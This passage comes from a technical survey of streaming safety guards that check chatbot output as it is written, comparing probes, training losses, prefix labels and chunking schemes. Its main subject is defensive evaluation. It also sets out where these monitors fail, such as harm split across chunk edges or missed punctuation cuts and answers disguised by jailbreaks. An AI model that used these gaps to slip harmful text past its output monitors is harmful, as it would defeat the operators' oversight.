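Here $\hat{s}_t$ is a new summary based on the current token and the old memory. At each token, the probe computes a gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1 for every number in the list. A gate near 1 replaces the old memory with the new summary, while a gate near 0 barely changes the memory, so one ambiguous word has little effect. The probe then pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it is already moving, to anticipate rising risk.

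The second difference is the loss. Like Xuan and colleagues, the Kelp team had only response-level labels. They assumed that a harmful answer starts out harmless and, once it becomes harmful, stays harmful. The loss therefore trains the probe to classify the first ten tokens as safe and to match the label of the whole answer on the last ten. Between those, it penalises abrupt changes in the score and any return from harmful to safe.

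With both parts, Kelp scored an F1 of 84.6 on the WildGuard prompts by its last verdict and 83.3 by the streaming rule. Neither part was enough alone. The memory with an ordinary loss scored 84.3 by the last verdict but only 50.9 by the streaming rule, and the new loss with a simple probe scored 66.7 and 41.2 respectively. Kelp added only 0.43 seconds to the 22.7 seconds the chatbot took to write 1,024 tokens.

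Kelp's loss assumes that a fixed number of tokens at the start are safe, which won't suit every answer. "Her home address is 14 Mill Lane" fits into about ten tokens, and Kelp's training would label all of them safe. ADTGuard avoids a fixed number of safe tokens. Wei and colleagues also start from response-level labels, but they refine the token targets during training and have the probe select which of the chatbot's layers to read as the text develops.

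NExT-Guard also needs no token labels, and Fang and colleagues call it "training-free". They start with Qwen3Guard-Gen, which classifies a text only after processing all of it, and reason that its activations must contain signs of harm along the way. To find these signs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features often match recognisable concepts.

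The method begins with a collection of texts already labelled safe or unsafe. For each text, Fang and colleagues record the highest activation that each feature reaches anywhere in it. They then give feature $j$ a weight

$$d_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those highest activations and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A feature gets a large weight if it is reliably stronger in unsafe texts. The 32 features with the largest weights become the guard. At each token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its weight, adds up the results and stops the stream if the total exceeds a threshold.

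The method avoids labelling tokens and retraining the guard, but "training-free" overstates this, because it still needs a trained autoencoder and labelled texts for choosing the features. Fang and colleagues say that public autoencoders are sufficient, but they report training one on Qwen3Guard-Gen for their experiments.

NExT-Guard's average F1 on three sets of answers was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming guards and 77.7 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, the model it came from. Nearly all of this lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 63.2. On the other two, NExT-Guard scored 3.6 and 2.2 points lower than Qwen3Guard-Gen. Such a large gain on only one benchmark looks more like a close match with SafeRLHF's definition of harm than better classification overall. The timing results are more encouraging, because in the test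 with 300 marked answers, NExT-Guard's stops followed the human marks more closely than those of the other two guards.

An operator can use a guard that reads a chatbot's activations only if it has access to those activations. A company that rents a chatbot from another firm usually gets only the text. A probe also depends on the model it was trained with. Kelp worked nearly as well on one Qwen model after training on answers from a larger one, but noticeably worse after training on answers from a Llama model. Guards that read text, like the Streaming Content Monitor, are easier to move between chatbots.

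### Are token scores too unstable?

The main objection to all these guards is that they classify fragments of text. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes the guards' decisions unstable and causes frequent false positives. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts to isolated keywords.

A token-level guard bases each score on the whole prefix, so the objection is mistaken if taken literally. A stronger version is that checking every token gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. The answers in Yu and colleagues' delay tests average 160 tokens, in 16 short sentences. If a guard had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks were independent, it would wrongly stop 1.6% of safe answers when checking every sentence and 14.8% when checking every token. The actual increase in false alarms should be smaller, because neighbouring prefixes are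 nearly identical, so their scores aren't independent, and because a guard can require more than one high score before it acts. How much smaller would have to be measured.

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream on five benchmarks. For each guard, the table gives the percentage of safe answers it flagged at any point, then the percentage of harmful answers it caught within two of what Yu and colleagues count as short sentences.

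| Benchmark | False positives: Stream | False positives: SentGuard | Caught early: Stream | Caught early: SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 3.80 | 4.62 | 89.74 | 92.31 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.00 | 4.49 | 52.82 | 88.73 |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.34 | 15.20 | 91.99 | 98.34 |
| BeaverTails | 10.79 | 7.92 | 76.63 | 83.50 |
| StreamSafe | 12.59 | about 4.8 | 36.94 | 89.75 |

(The figure of 4.8 follows from SentGuard's reported average of 7.41.)

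Scoring every token does not seem to make false alarms frequent in general. Stream has fewer false alarms than SentGuard on XSTest and WildGuardTest, almost exactly as many on Safe-RLHF, clearly more on BeaverTails, and far more on StreamSafe, which resembles SentGuard's training data.

However, the false positives alone make Stream look better than it is, because it also caught fewer harmful answers early on every benchmark, with a gap of 36 points on WildGuardTest. A higher threshold would reduce both false positives and catches, so a fair comparison would set both guards' thresholds to give the same false positive rate and then count the harmful answers caught. Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. BeaverTails doesn't need this adjustment, since SentGuard did better on both measures there. Overall, SentGuard looks like the better guard in these tests.

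Sentences may not be the reason, because SentGuard also had different training data, with many examples of prefixes taken from around the point where an answer becomes unsafe. In the same tests, Qwen3Guard-Gen raised extra false alarms when it checked at sentence ends, so checking there isn't enough to make a guard stable. Training also mattered for Kelp, whose streaming F1 rose from 50.9 to 83.3 when the loss changed but the memory and schedule stayed the same. Much of the instability that critics attribute to token-level scoring seems to come from training guards to be right at the end of an answer and then acting on their verdicts in the middle.

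Streaming guards block some harmless answers on sensitive subjects and miss some harm that a jailbreak has disguised. Wang and colleagues trace both failures to the guard having to judge an answer without the text that comes next. Better training can't remove all of this problem, which affects any guard that acts before the end of an answer to some degree, including one that waits for the end of a sentence. To act sooner than that, a token-level guard has to rely on less text.

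*PGuard* supports one remedy, in which a token-level guard scores all traffic and passes only the flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about it. A spike at "up" would then trigger a second check of the joke instead of cutting it off.

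## The case for sentences and fixed windows

Supporters of sentence-level checking want the guard to check text at the end of each sentence, because a sentence is usually the smallest piece of text that makes a claim or gives an instruction. For example, a reader can't decide whether "Her home address is" breaks a rule against sharing personal information until the sentence is completed with "14 Mill Lane, Ashford."

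Waiting also reduces the number of checks. The short "sentences" that Yu and colleagues use average about ten tokens, so a guard that checks after each one runs about a tenth as often as one that checks after each token. This matters little for a guard that scores tokens with a small added layer, but a lot for one that generates its verdict as text, because it would otherwise have to generate a verdict for every token.

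The company Guardrails AI makes a toolkit for checking model output, and by default each check waits for about a sentence of text. The company's *How we rewrote LLM streaming to deal with validation failures* explains that each check can wait for as much text as its task requires. It says a check for personal information needs no more than one sentence, while a check for politeness may need more because of sarcasm.

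One sentence isn't always enough for personal information either. An answer might say, "Maria Lopez teaches at the primary school. She lives at 14 Mill Lane." A guard that reads only the second sentence finds an address but not the name of the person who lives there. A thought can also continue past the end of a sentence, as in the answer about the mayor, where the denial came one sentence after the rumour.

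### How SentGuard works

SentGuard, from June 2026, is the most fully documented guard of this kind. It is built on a general-purpose language model with 4 billion parameters. The service collects the chatbot's tokens in a hidden buffer until a punctuation mark arrives. SentGuard then checks the user's prompt and everything the chatbot has written so far, and the service shows the new piece only if it passes. The chatbot writes the next piece during this check, which hides most of the delay.

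SentGuard is instructed to judge only the answer, not the prompt, and is told that the answer may be incomplete. It labels the answer safe, uncertain or unsafe, then adds a few words of evidence, such as whether the chatbot is refusing, how high the risk is and which categories of harm apply. The label comes first so that the service can act on it without waiting for the evidence.

"Unsafe" means the text already contains clearly harmful help or breaks the policy. "Uncertain" means the text shows warning signs but there is not yet enough evidence. More text may turn an uncertain answer into a safe or unsafe one, whereas an answer Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" can stay controversial to the end. An operator can stop the stream on both "uncertain" and "unsafe" (the strict setting) or only on "unsafe" (the loose setting).

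To train the guard, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a collection of about 62,000 full and partial conversations. About 8,900 are full conversations. Some of these came from an existing public dataset, and language models generated the rest by giving both safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests. The remaining 52,600 are prefixes of the full conversations, chosen to show the guard where an answer turns harmful.

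Suppose an unsafe answer has ten pieces and the first harmful one is the fifth. The prefix ending with the fourth piece gets a safe label, and so does one shorter prefix picked at random. The prefixes ending with the fifth, sixth and seventh pieces get unsafe labels, as does the complete answer. A safe answer contributes its complete text and one prefix from its first half, both with safe labels.

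The published description of this procedure must leave something out. As described, the procedure yields at most six prefixes per conversation, but the training set has 49,000 prefixes from about 7,000 conversations, or about seven each. The description also has no step that would label a prefix "uncertain", and the dataset's statistics combine uncertain and unsafe examples, so it's unclear how often the "uncertain" label appears in SentGuard's training data.

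Training has two stages. In the first, SentGuard learns from full conversations only, which teaches it the output format and how to judge a finished answer. The second stage adds the prefixes, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ measures how badly the guard predicts the correct output for complete answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$ does the same for prefixes. Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4, so the guard's mistakes on prefixes count four times as much. Training took two hours on a single graphics processor.

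### How early it catches harm

With its strict setting, SentGuard flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two pieces and 7.41% of safe answers at some point, across five benchmarks. The loose setting would flag fewer safe answers, but it would catch some unsafe ones later or miss them.

The detection figure is high partly because SentGuard flags many answers almost immediately. After one piece, it had caught 83.5% of the unsafe answers in WildGuardTest and 96.4% of those in Safe-RLHF. Many answers can hardly contain anything harmful after about ten tokens, so SentGuard is probably relying on the prompt, which it receives but is instructed not to judge, and on whether the answer opens by agreeing to help. This works well on WildGuardTest, where SentGuard wrongly flagged only 4.49% of safe answers. It might work less well on answers that open with a refusal and then comply, or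 that turn harmful only after several harmless paragraphs.

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with a version trained only on complete answers to see what the prefixes contribute. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers each version caught.

| Caught within | WildGuardTest: complete answers only | WildGuardTest: with prefixes | StreamSafe: complete answers only | StreamSafe: with prefixes |
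|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 piece | 53.87 | 83.45 | 49.90 | 54.55 |
| 2 pieces | 61.27 | 88.73 | 66.92 | 89.75 |
| 4 pieces | 70.77 | 92.61 | 91.30 | 96.32 |

Yu and colleagues argue that the prefixes did more than shift the threshold, because the gains persist at later pieces. But a guard that flags text more readily would also catch more at every point. False positive rates for both versions would settle the matter, but they report only SentGuard's. Prefix training still clearly helps, because SentGuard's false positive rate on WildGuardTest is only 4.49%. Even if the version trained without prefixes had no false positives there, prefix training would have added just 4.49 points, compared with a 27-point gain in detection at two pieces.

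The choice of base model made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues repeated the training on four Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and detection within two pieces on StreamSafe stayed between 89.56% and 89.75%. They credit the data and their training method, which seems right. But neither experiment varied where the checks fall, so neither is evidence for sentences in particular.

### What remains of the contrast with token scoring

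SentGuard rereads the whole prefix at each check, so at the end of a sentence it has the same text that a token-level guard has at that token. The two kinds of guard differ in when they check, but SentGuard's pieces also end at commas, which makes the difference smaller than the word "sentence" suggests. For example, SentGuard splits "Her home address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." into two pieces. The first piece of "If the alarm rings, leave by the back door." is "If the alarm rings,", which is no more a complete claim than "Her home address is". The argument about complete claims therefore supports real sentences better than it supports SentGuard's pieces.

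The benchmark results can't show whether checking at punctuation is better than checking at every token. Yu and colleagues gave every guard, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, the answers in the same pieces, and they don't explain whether a high score in the middle of a piece counted as a flag. Qwen3Guard-Stream's false positive rate of 4.00% on WildGuardTest may therefore come from checks at punctuation marks rather than at every token.

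The same tests compare different guards on the same schedule, and they add to the evidence from Qwen3Guard-Gen that checking at sentence ends doesn't by itself make a guard stable. On BeaverTails, the share of safe answers flagged ranged from 6% for Llama Guard 4 to 25% for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model given only a written instruction. On StreamSafe, it ranged from about 5% for SentGuard to 59% for Llama Guard 3.

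A direct test would be to train two copies of SentGuard, one on prefixes that end at punctuation and one on prefixes that end at every tenth token, and compare how many unsafe answers each catches at the same false positive rate. Yu and colleagues didn't run it. The first copy would probably do a little better, since fewer of its checks would fall in the middle of a phrase.

Sentence-level checking saves compute, so the guard can be a full language model that writes out a label and its evidence. The case for sentences is much weaker for a guard that reads the chatbot's own activations and needs little compute.

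### Text without sentences

Chatbots also write code, tables and lists, and a punctuation rule can split them oddly. SentGuard's splitter cuts after every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, in English or Chinese form, with no exception for abbreviations, decimals, web addresses or code. Yu and colleagues report no results by format or language, so the examples in the next table follow from the splitter's rules, not from tests.

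| Text | Where the splitter cuts |
|---|---|
| The email address j.smith@example.com | After "j." and "smith@example.", leaving "com" |
| A bulleted list with no punctuation | Nowhere |
| A numbered list with no other punctuation | After "1.", "2." and so on, so each item ends up with the next item's number |
| A table with vertical bars between cells | Only where a cell contains one of the marks |
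| The code `send(name, address)` | After "name," |
| Hindi that ends sentences with the traditional vertical stroke | Only at commas and other marks on the list |

Extra cuts do limited damage, but missing cuts are worse. With extra cuts, the guard runs more often than it needs to and sometimes at odd places, but it still reads everything before each check. With missing cuts, a long bulleted list may go unchecked until the next punctuation mark. If the service holds text until the next check, the list stays hidden until then, and if the service shows text immediately, the user can read the whole list before the guard does. The same problem occurs in Thai, which usually separates sentences with spaces, and in very long English sentences without commas.

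The splitter keeps only pieces that end in one of its marks, so if an answer closes with "Her number is 555 0142" and no full stop, the training prefixes leave that sentence out. Yu and colleagues' formal definition of the schedule does include a check when the chatbot stops writing, and a live service should have one too.

A simple fix is to check at a punctuation mark or after a set number of tokens, whichever comes first. With a limit of 30 tokens, the classifier would check the bulleted list regularly, and ordinary prose would rarely reach the limit.

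For code, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a much larger unit. Its *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* advises developers to check generated code when it is complete, or just before a program saves it, much as programmers run tests before committing a change rather than after every line. The main reason is to reduce the number of checks. A function of 5,000 characters takes 100 checks at the default of one per 50 characters, but only five at one per 1,000. The guide doesn't compare how many problems each schedule catches.

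### Fixed windows

A fixed window avoids the punctuation problem because the service counts tokens or characters and sends them to the guard once it has a set number. The same rule works for Thai, Python and bulleted lists, and the operator can predict the number of checks from the length of the answer.

Windows also work with guards that weren't designed for streaming, because each window is a short text to classify. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes an add-on that collects a set number of tokens, such as 50, and sends them to Amazon's existing guard. The guard's workload also grows only in proportion to the answer's length. A guard that checks 200 new tokens at a time and rereads the 50 before them reads 1,200 tokens in total to cover a 1,000-token answer. A guard that reread the whole prefix after every ten tokens would read 50,500, unless it stored its earlier calculations.

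NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft sell or publish tools that check streams in chunks, with very different settings. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains that in NeMo Guardrails, the company's toolkit, chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give the guard more context, while chunks of 128 tokens reduce delay but may miss violations that cross from one chunk to the next.

Amazon's default interval is far smaller, at 50 characters, or about 12 English tokens, according to *StreamingConfigurations*, an AWS reference page for Bedrock agents. That is close to the length of a SentGuard "sentence". A chunk can also end in the middle of a word. In the page's example, which uses an interval of three characters, the first pieces of "Hello, I am an Agent" are "Hel" and "lo, ".

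Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for the content filter on its Azure cloud service. The default mode holds each chunk until the filter has checked it. The asynchronous mode shows text immediately, and Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of any violation. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter's notice of protected material covers 991 characters, all of which may already be on the screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers use the filter's messages to remove such text.

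| Product and mode | New text per check | Earlier text reread | Shown before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, default | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, default (AWS) | 50 characters | Not stated | No |
| Azure content filter, default (Microsoft) | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Azure content filter, asynchronous (Microsoft) | Not stated; signal within about 1,000 characters | Not stated | Yes |

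Amazon also has an asynchronous mode, but AWS warns that it can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the user may already have seen it. OpenAI's toolkit offers a similar choice but doesn't specify a chunk size. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, by default all checks finish before the user sees anything, while in streaming mode they run as the text appears.

These guides show what companies consider practical, but none reports a detection or false positive rate for its settings. They therefore can't show that 200 tokens is better than 50 characters, or that either is better than a sentence.

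### What falls between two windows

Fixed windows are weakest at their edges. If one window ends after "Her home address is 14" and the next starts with "Mill Lane, Ashford", neither contains the whole disclosure. The usual remedy is to overlap the windows, and the benefit can be calculated exactly.

If each window contains $W$ tokens and shares $O$ of them with the previous window, the worst place for a passage to start is one token before a new window begins. The new window misses the passage's first token, so the whole passage has to fit in the old window, which has only that token and the $O$ shared tokens left. A passage that starts there therefore fits in a single window only if it is at most $O+1$ tokens long.

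With $W = 200$ and $O = 50$, only passages of up to 51 tokens, or about 38 English words, are certain to fall inside a single window. This limit doesn't depend on $W$. In NVIDIA's diagram, every window after the first has 250 tokens, of which 200 are new, and the limit is still 51. According to NVIDIA's manual, the overlap lets the guard evaluate a complete sentence that spans two chunks. That is true of most sentences, but a 60-token sentence may not fit inside any single window, depending on where it starts.

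Larger windows do make cuts less frequent. If a passage of $L$ tokens starts at a random position, and $L$ is between $O+1$ and $W$, the chance that no window contains all of it is

$$\frac{L - O - 1}{W - O}.$$

The next table applies this to a 60-token passage (two or three ordinary sentences) under each of the three configurations in NVIDIA's manual.

| Configuration | New tokens | Reread tokens | Longest passage certain to fit | Chance of cutting a 60-token passage |
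|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 | 50 | 51 | 4.5% |
| Low-latency | 50 | 20 | 21 | 78% |
| Safety-first | 300 | 75 | 76 | 0% |

A cut matters most when each half is harmless on its own, because otherwise a guard may still recognise the harm from one half. Suppose a chatbot names Maria Lopez at token 120 and writes "She lives at 14 Mill Lane" from token 205 onwards. With the default configuration, the first window ends at token 200, before the address, and the second begins at token 151, after the name. A list longer than the window causes the same problem on a larger scale.

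Without overlap, fixed windows are guaranteed to keep only a single token or character intact. The sample code in AWS's guide to code generation cuts finished code every 1,000 characters with no overlap, even though the guide recommends these checks for catching access keys that a model writes into a program. A 40-character key that starts at a random position has a 3.9% chance of being split between two checks. With 50-character windows and no overlap, the chance would be 78%. An overlap of 39 characters would ensure that every 40-character key appears whole in at least one window.

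Fixed windows can miss some patterns however much they overlap. Frost considers rules that look for an opening phrase and a closing phrase on the same line, with any amount of text between them. A model can write a line so long that no window contains both phrases. Frost's system instead records how much of each pattern it has matched so far and carries that record from chunk to chunk, which takes much less memory than keeping the text.

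Chunk edges can also create matches that later text removes. A rule that looks for the word "cat" finds it when a chunk ends in "cat", even if the next chunk begins with "s". Frost's system treats such a match as provisional and drops it if the word continues. But if the provisional match completes a forbidden combination, the system stops the stream without waiting for the next letter.

Frost's method works only for patterns that someone can write down exactly. A learned guard can get a similar benefit by carrying a running summary of the answer from token to token, as Kelp does, or by rereading the whole answer at each check, as SentGuard does. Either approach works with a fixed schedule, so an operator who wants a check every 200 tokens doesn't have to limit the guard to the last 250 tokens.

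## What label an unfinished answer should carry

Suppose a chatbot gets the same question about a teacher twice. One reply is "Maria Lopez has taught here since 2011. Her home address is 14 Mill Lane, Ashford." The other is "Maria Lopez has taught here since 2011. Her home address is not something I can share." Only the first reply is unsafe, but the two are identical up to "is". Anyone who trains a guard on prefixes has to decide how to label that shared opening.

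If every prefix takes the label of its complete answer, an opening shared by a harmful and a harmless answer is labelled unsafe in one and safe in the other. A classifier can't distinguish the two answers from the opening alone, so training pushes its score towards 0.5. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used such labels. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that the opening is harmless however the answer ends, so its score should be low.

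A value of 0.5 may be a good estimate of the chance that the answer will end up unsafe, but it poorly describes what the user has read so far. Researchers disagree about whether a guard should learn to predict the final outcome or assess the text so far, and the choice affects when the guard stops the stream.

### Giving a harmless opening little weight

Cunningham and colleagues keep the full-answer label but change how much each token counts in training. Their guard is a probe that gives a logit at each token. A positive logit means that harm is more likely than not. They average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't dominate, and call the average $\bar z_t$. The loss is

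$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the full answer, $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability, and $\tau$, which is set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and the highest-scoring positions get most of the weight.

Suppose a harmful answer has 20 scored positions, and the probe gives the first ten a logit of −3 (a 5% chance of harm) and the last ten a logit of 3 (95%). With equal weights, the first ten would add about 1.5 to the loss, and training would push their scores up. With the softmax weights, they get 0.25% of the total weight and add less than 0.01, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss.

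Now suppose a safe answer has a logit of 3 at one position and −3 at the other 19. Equal weights give a loss of about 0.2, but the softmax weights give 2.9. If the two answers share an opening, training on the safe one sharply lowers a high score there, while training on the harmful one barely raises a low score, so the opening ends up with a low score. Cunningham and colleagues argue that false alarms deserve this heavy penalty because a single flag blocks everything after it.

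The weights are relative, so the probe can't get a low loss on a harmful answer by scoring every position as harmless. If every position has a logit of −3, the weights are equal and the loss is about 3. But scoring a single position confidently as harmful is enough to make the loss small, so recognising harm promptly reduces the loss only slightly further.

Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They set each version to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and softmax weights each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best, letting through about 1.4%. The combination also beat the original Constitutional Classifiers loss, which moves gradually to the highest score so far. These tests counted a flag anywhere in an answer as a success, so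 they don't show directly that the probe avoids flagging harmless openings.

### Marking the point where harm begins

A more direct solution is to label the opening safe. Onset labels mark every token as safe until the unsafe content begins, and every token from that point on as unsafe. In the reply about Maria Lopez, the label would change at "14", or perhaps at "Mill", since a house number doesn't identify anyone without a street.

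The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method that the Qwen Team used to find this point when training Qwen3Guard-Stream. The method starts with an answer already labeled unsafe or controversial. For each prefix, several language models write continuations, and Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the completed texts. A prefix fails this check if at least 85% of its completions are unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human labels in a pilot. A large language model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what follows. The onset is the first token at which the text fails both checks, and every later token gets the label of the full answer.

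The team added the judge because continuations can overstate the risk. A language model may go on to write something harmful whatever the latest token was. If 18 of 20 continuations (90%) of "Her home address is" supply an address, continuations alone would put the onset at "is". The judge rejects that position because the text contains no address.

The continuations also correct the judge, which might label "There is a rumour that the mayor took bribes" unsafe on its own. But if 6 of 20 continuations deny the rumour, only 70% of the completions are unsafe, and the sentence keeps its safe label. The combined test therefore flags text that is already unsafe and likely to stay unsafe as the answer continues.

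People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. In answers that included the chatbot's reasoning, the classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

Lenin and colleagues built much of the data for HaloGuard 2.0 with a known onset, which they define as the first character of the earliest passage that makes an answer unsafe under the relevant policy. For their second training phase, they had a language model write the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the boundary is exact. They also paired each safe answer with an unsafe one that replies to the same prompt in similar words, like the two replies about Maria Lopez.

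Their first phase, with 478,532 answers, used a less exact method, in which a judge model quoted the first unsafe passage and software located the quotation in the answer. Only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in that phase had any safe text before the harm, compared with 51.2% in the second. With so few answers that turn unsafe partway through, a guard can do well in training by judging only the prompt.

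HaloGuard's loss also gives extra weight to tokens within 16 positions of a change from safe to unsafe. They count five times as much as other tokens in the first phase and three times as much in the second. If a 200-token answer turns harmful at token 100, the 33 tokens around that point carry about half the total weight in the first phase. The softmax-weighted loss does not weight tokens by their distance from the change.

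HaloGuard 2.0 averages an F1 of 83.6 on six English benchmarks, compared with 81.0 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. This comparison favours HaloGuard, because Lenin and colleagues designed the second phase partly around an earlier version's mistakes on the same six benchmarks. They screened out the test answers and near copies, but the new examples still targeted weaknesses that the benchmarks exposed. They also don't report results without the extra weight near the onset, so how much that weight contributes is unknown.

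Another of their results suggests that benchmark F1 is a poor guide to how well a model detects onset. The released guard averages the parameters of the first-phase model and a copy fine-tuned on the second-phase data. In an earlier round of this work, the fine-tuned copy had an onset recall of 72.6% on answers that turn harmful partway through, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model. Yet the averaged model had the higher benchmark F1, 81.0 against 76.3. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a version closer to the fine-tuned copy may suit services where catching harm early matters more.

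### Forecasting from sampled continuations

StreamGuard, the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, also learns from sampled continuations, but its label is the forecast itself. For a prompt $x$ and prefix $y_{\le t}$, the target is

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t},\; \tilde y^{(m)}\big),$$

where $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is one of $M$ continuations and $O$ is a safety judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer. The standard version uses 16 continuations, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. If 12 of them supply Maria Lopez's address and score 1, while the other four withhold it and score 0, the target at "is" is 0.75. Both replies get that target there. Only the last token takes the label of the answer that the chatbot actually wrote.

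*Predict, Don't React* contrasts this with giving each prefix the final label, which would mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer. Averaged over many answers with the same opening, final labels also estimate the chance of harm, so the two methods have the same ideal score if the training answers resemble the sampled continuations. But a thirty-token opening rarely occurs twice in a training set, and with final labels the guard gets a single 0 or 1 for it, which is a much noisier estimate than StreamGuard's average of 16 sampled continuations.

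Forecasts are also easier to reuse than onset labels tied to particular tokens, because different models split text into tokens differently. A small Gemma model, which has a different tokenizer, reached an average F1 of 81.3 on answers when trained on StreamGuard's existing targets. Not every token needs a forecast, either. The largest StreamGuard reached an F1 of 81.9 when only about one token in eight had a target.

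By comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream, also with 8 billion parameters, scores 80.4 in its strict mode. More than half of StreamGuard's net gain comes from one of the six benchmarks, SafeRLHF, where it leads by 4.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 81.0, only 0.9 points behind StreamGuard. The guards also have different base models and training data, so the forecasts may not account for the whole difference.

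The timing test used the Qwen Team's 813 answers and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and missed 4.9% altogether, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Of the answers each guard caught, StreamGuard caught about 97% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 98%. StreamGuard therefore did better on this test because it missed fewer answers, and the results give no sign that it reacts sooner.

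The test could hardly show an earlier reaction anyway, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers and a flag on the first word counts as on time. Every answer in the set is also unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything immediately would get a perfect score. The separate false positive rate on XSTest is a useful check, and it is almost equal for the two guards, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

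*Predict, Don't React* also compares versions of the largest StreamGuard that differ in how they combine the continuations' scores to make the forecast, or in which models wrote the continuations. The table shows the results, with false positive rates for XSTest.

| Training target | Average F1 | On time (%) | Missed (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, four models | 81.9 | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
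| Highest score, four models | 79.0 | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Lowest score, four models | 80.9 | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Mean, one Llama model | 80.9 | 93.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Mean, one Qwen model | 80.4 | 85.9 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

If the label is the highest score among a prefix's continuations, one harmful continuation is enough to make it high. A guard trained on these labels stops more harmful answers in time but also interrupts more safe ones. Training on Llama's continuations gave an on-time rate nearly eight points higher than training on Qwen's. The guard's forecasts partly reflect how the models that wrote the continuations tend to answer, and the chatbot it protects may answer differently.

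### Letting the guard refine its own labels

Sampling 16 continuations for each prefix takes a lot of work, and so does finding onsets. ADTGuard, a probe from October 2026, needs only a label for each complete answer. To train it, Wei and colleagues first label every token in a harmful answer 1. After each pass through the training data, they move the labels towards the pattern of where the probe's score rose.

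To do this, they add up the rises in the score and ignore any falls. Let $c_t$ be the share of the total rise that has happened by token $t$. The next target is

$$q_t = \beta + (1-\beta)\,c_t.$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the first pass and 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0 in the next four. Safe answers keep the label 0 throughout. The table shows an invented example with rounded scores. Each word is one token, and the answer ends at "14". For simplicity, the scores stay the same in every pass.

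| Token | Previous score | Share of rise, $c_t$ | Target when $\beta = 0.5$ | Target when $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| home | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| address | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The opening loses most of its unsafe label. Labels can move within the answer, but some unsafe label always remains because the last token keeps a target of 1 however small the total rise was.

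To measure how much refined labels help, Wei and colleagues trained a version that kept the label 1 on every token of a harmful answer. That version had an F1 of 92.7 when judged by its score at the last token. Its F1 fell to 87.7, with 137 false positives and 10 misses, when a high score anywhere in the answer counted as a flag. Under the same rule, the version with refined labels had an F1 of 93.6, with 38 false positives and 31 misses. This is good evidence for the shared-opening argument, because the version with unrefined labels judged finished answers well and went wrong mainly on unfinished ones. However, both versions used a threshold of 0.5, and a higher one might have removed some of the false positives without new labels.

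When the guards were trained on the same datasets, ADTGuard had a higher streaming F1 than Qwen3Guard-Stream on four of five datasets, by 0.6 to 5.1 points, and a lower one on the fifth, by 4.4. It beat Kelp, the best of the other probes in the test, by 25.8 points on one dataset. That result may understate Kelp's performance, because Kelp scored only 60.1 there, while its developers had reported 83.3 on answers to prompts from the same source.

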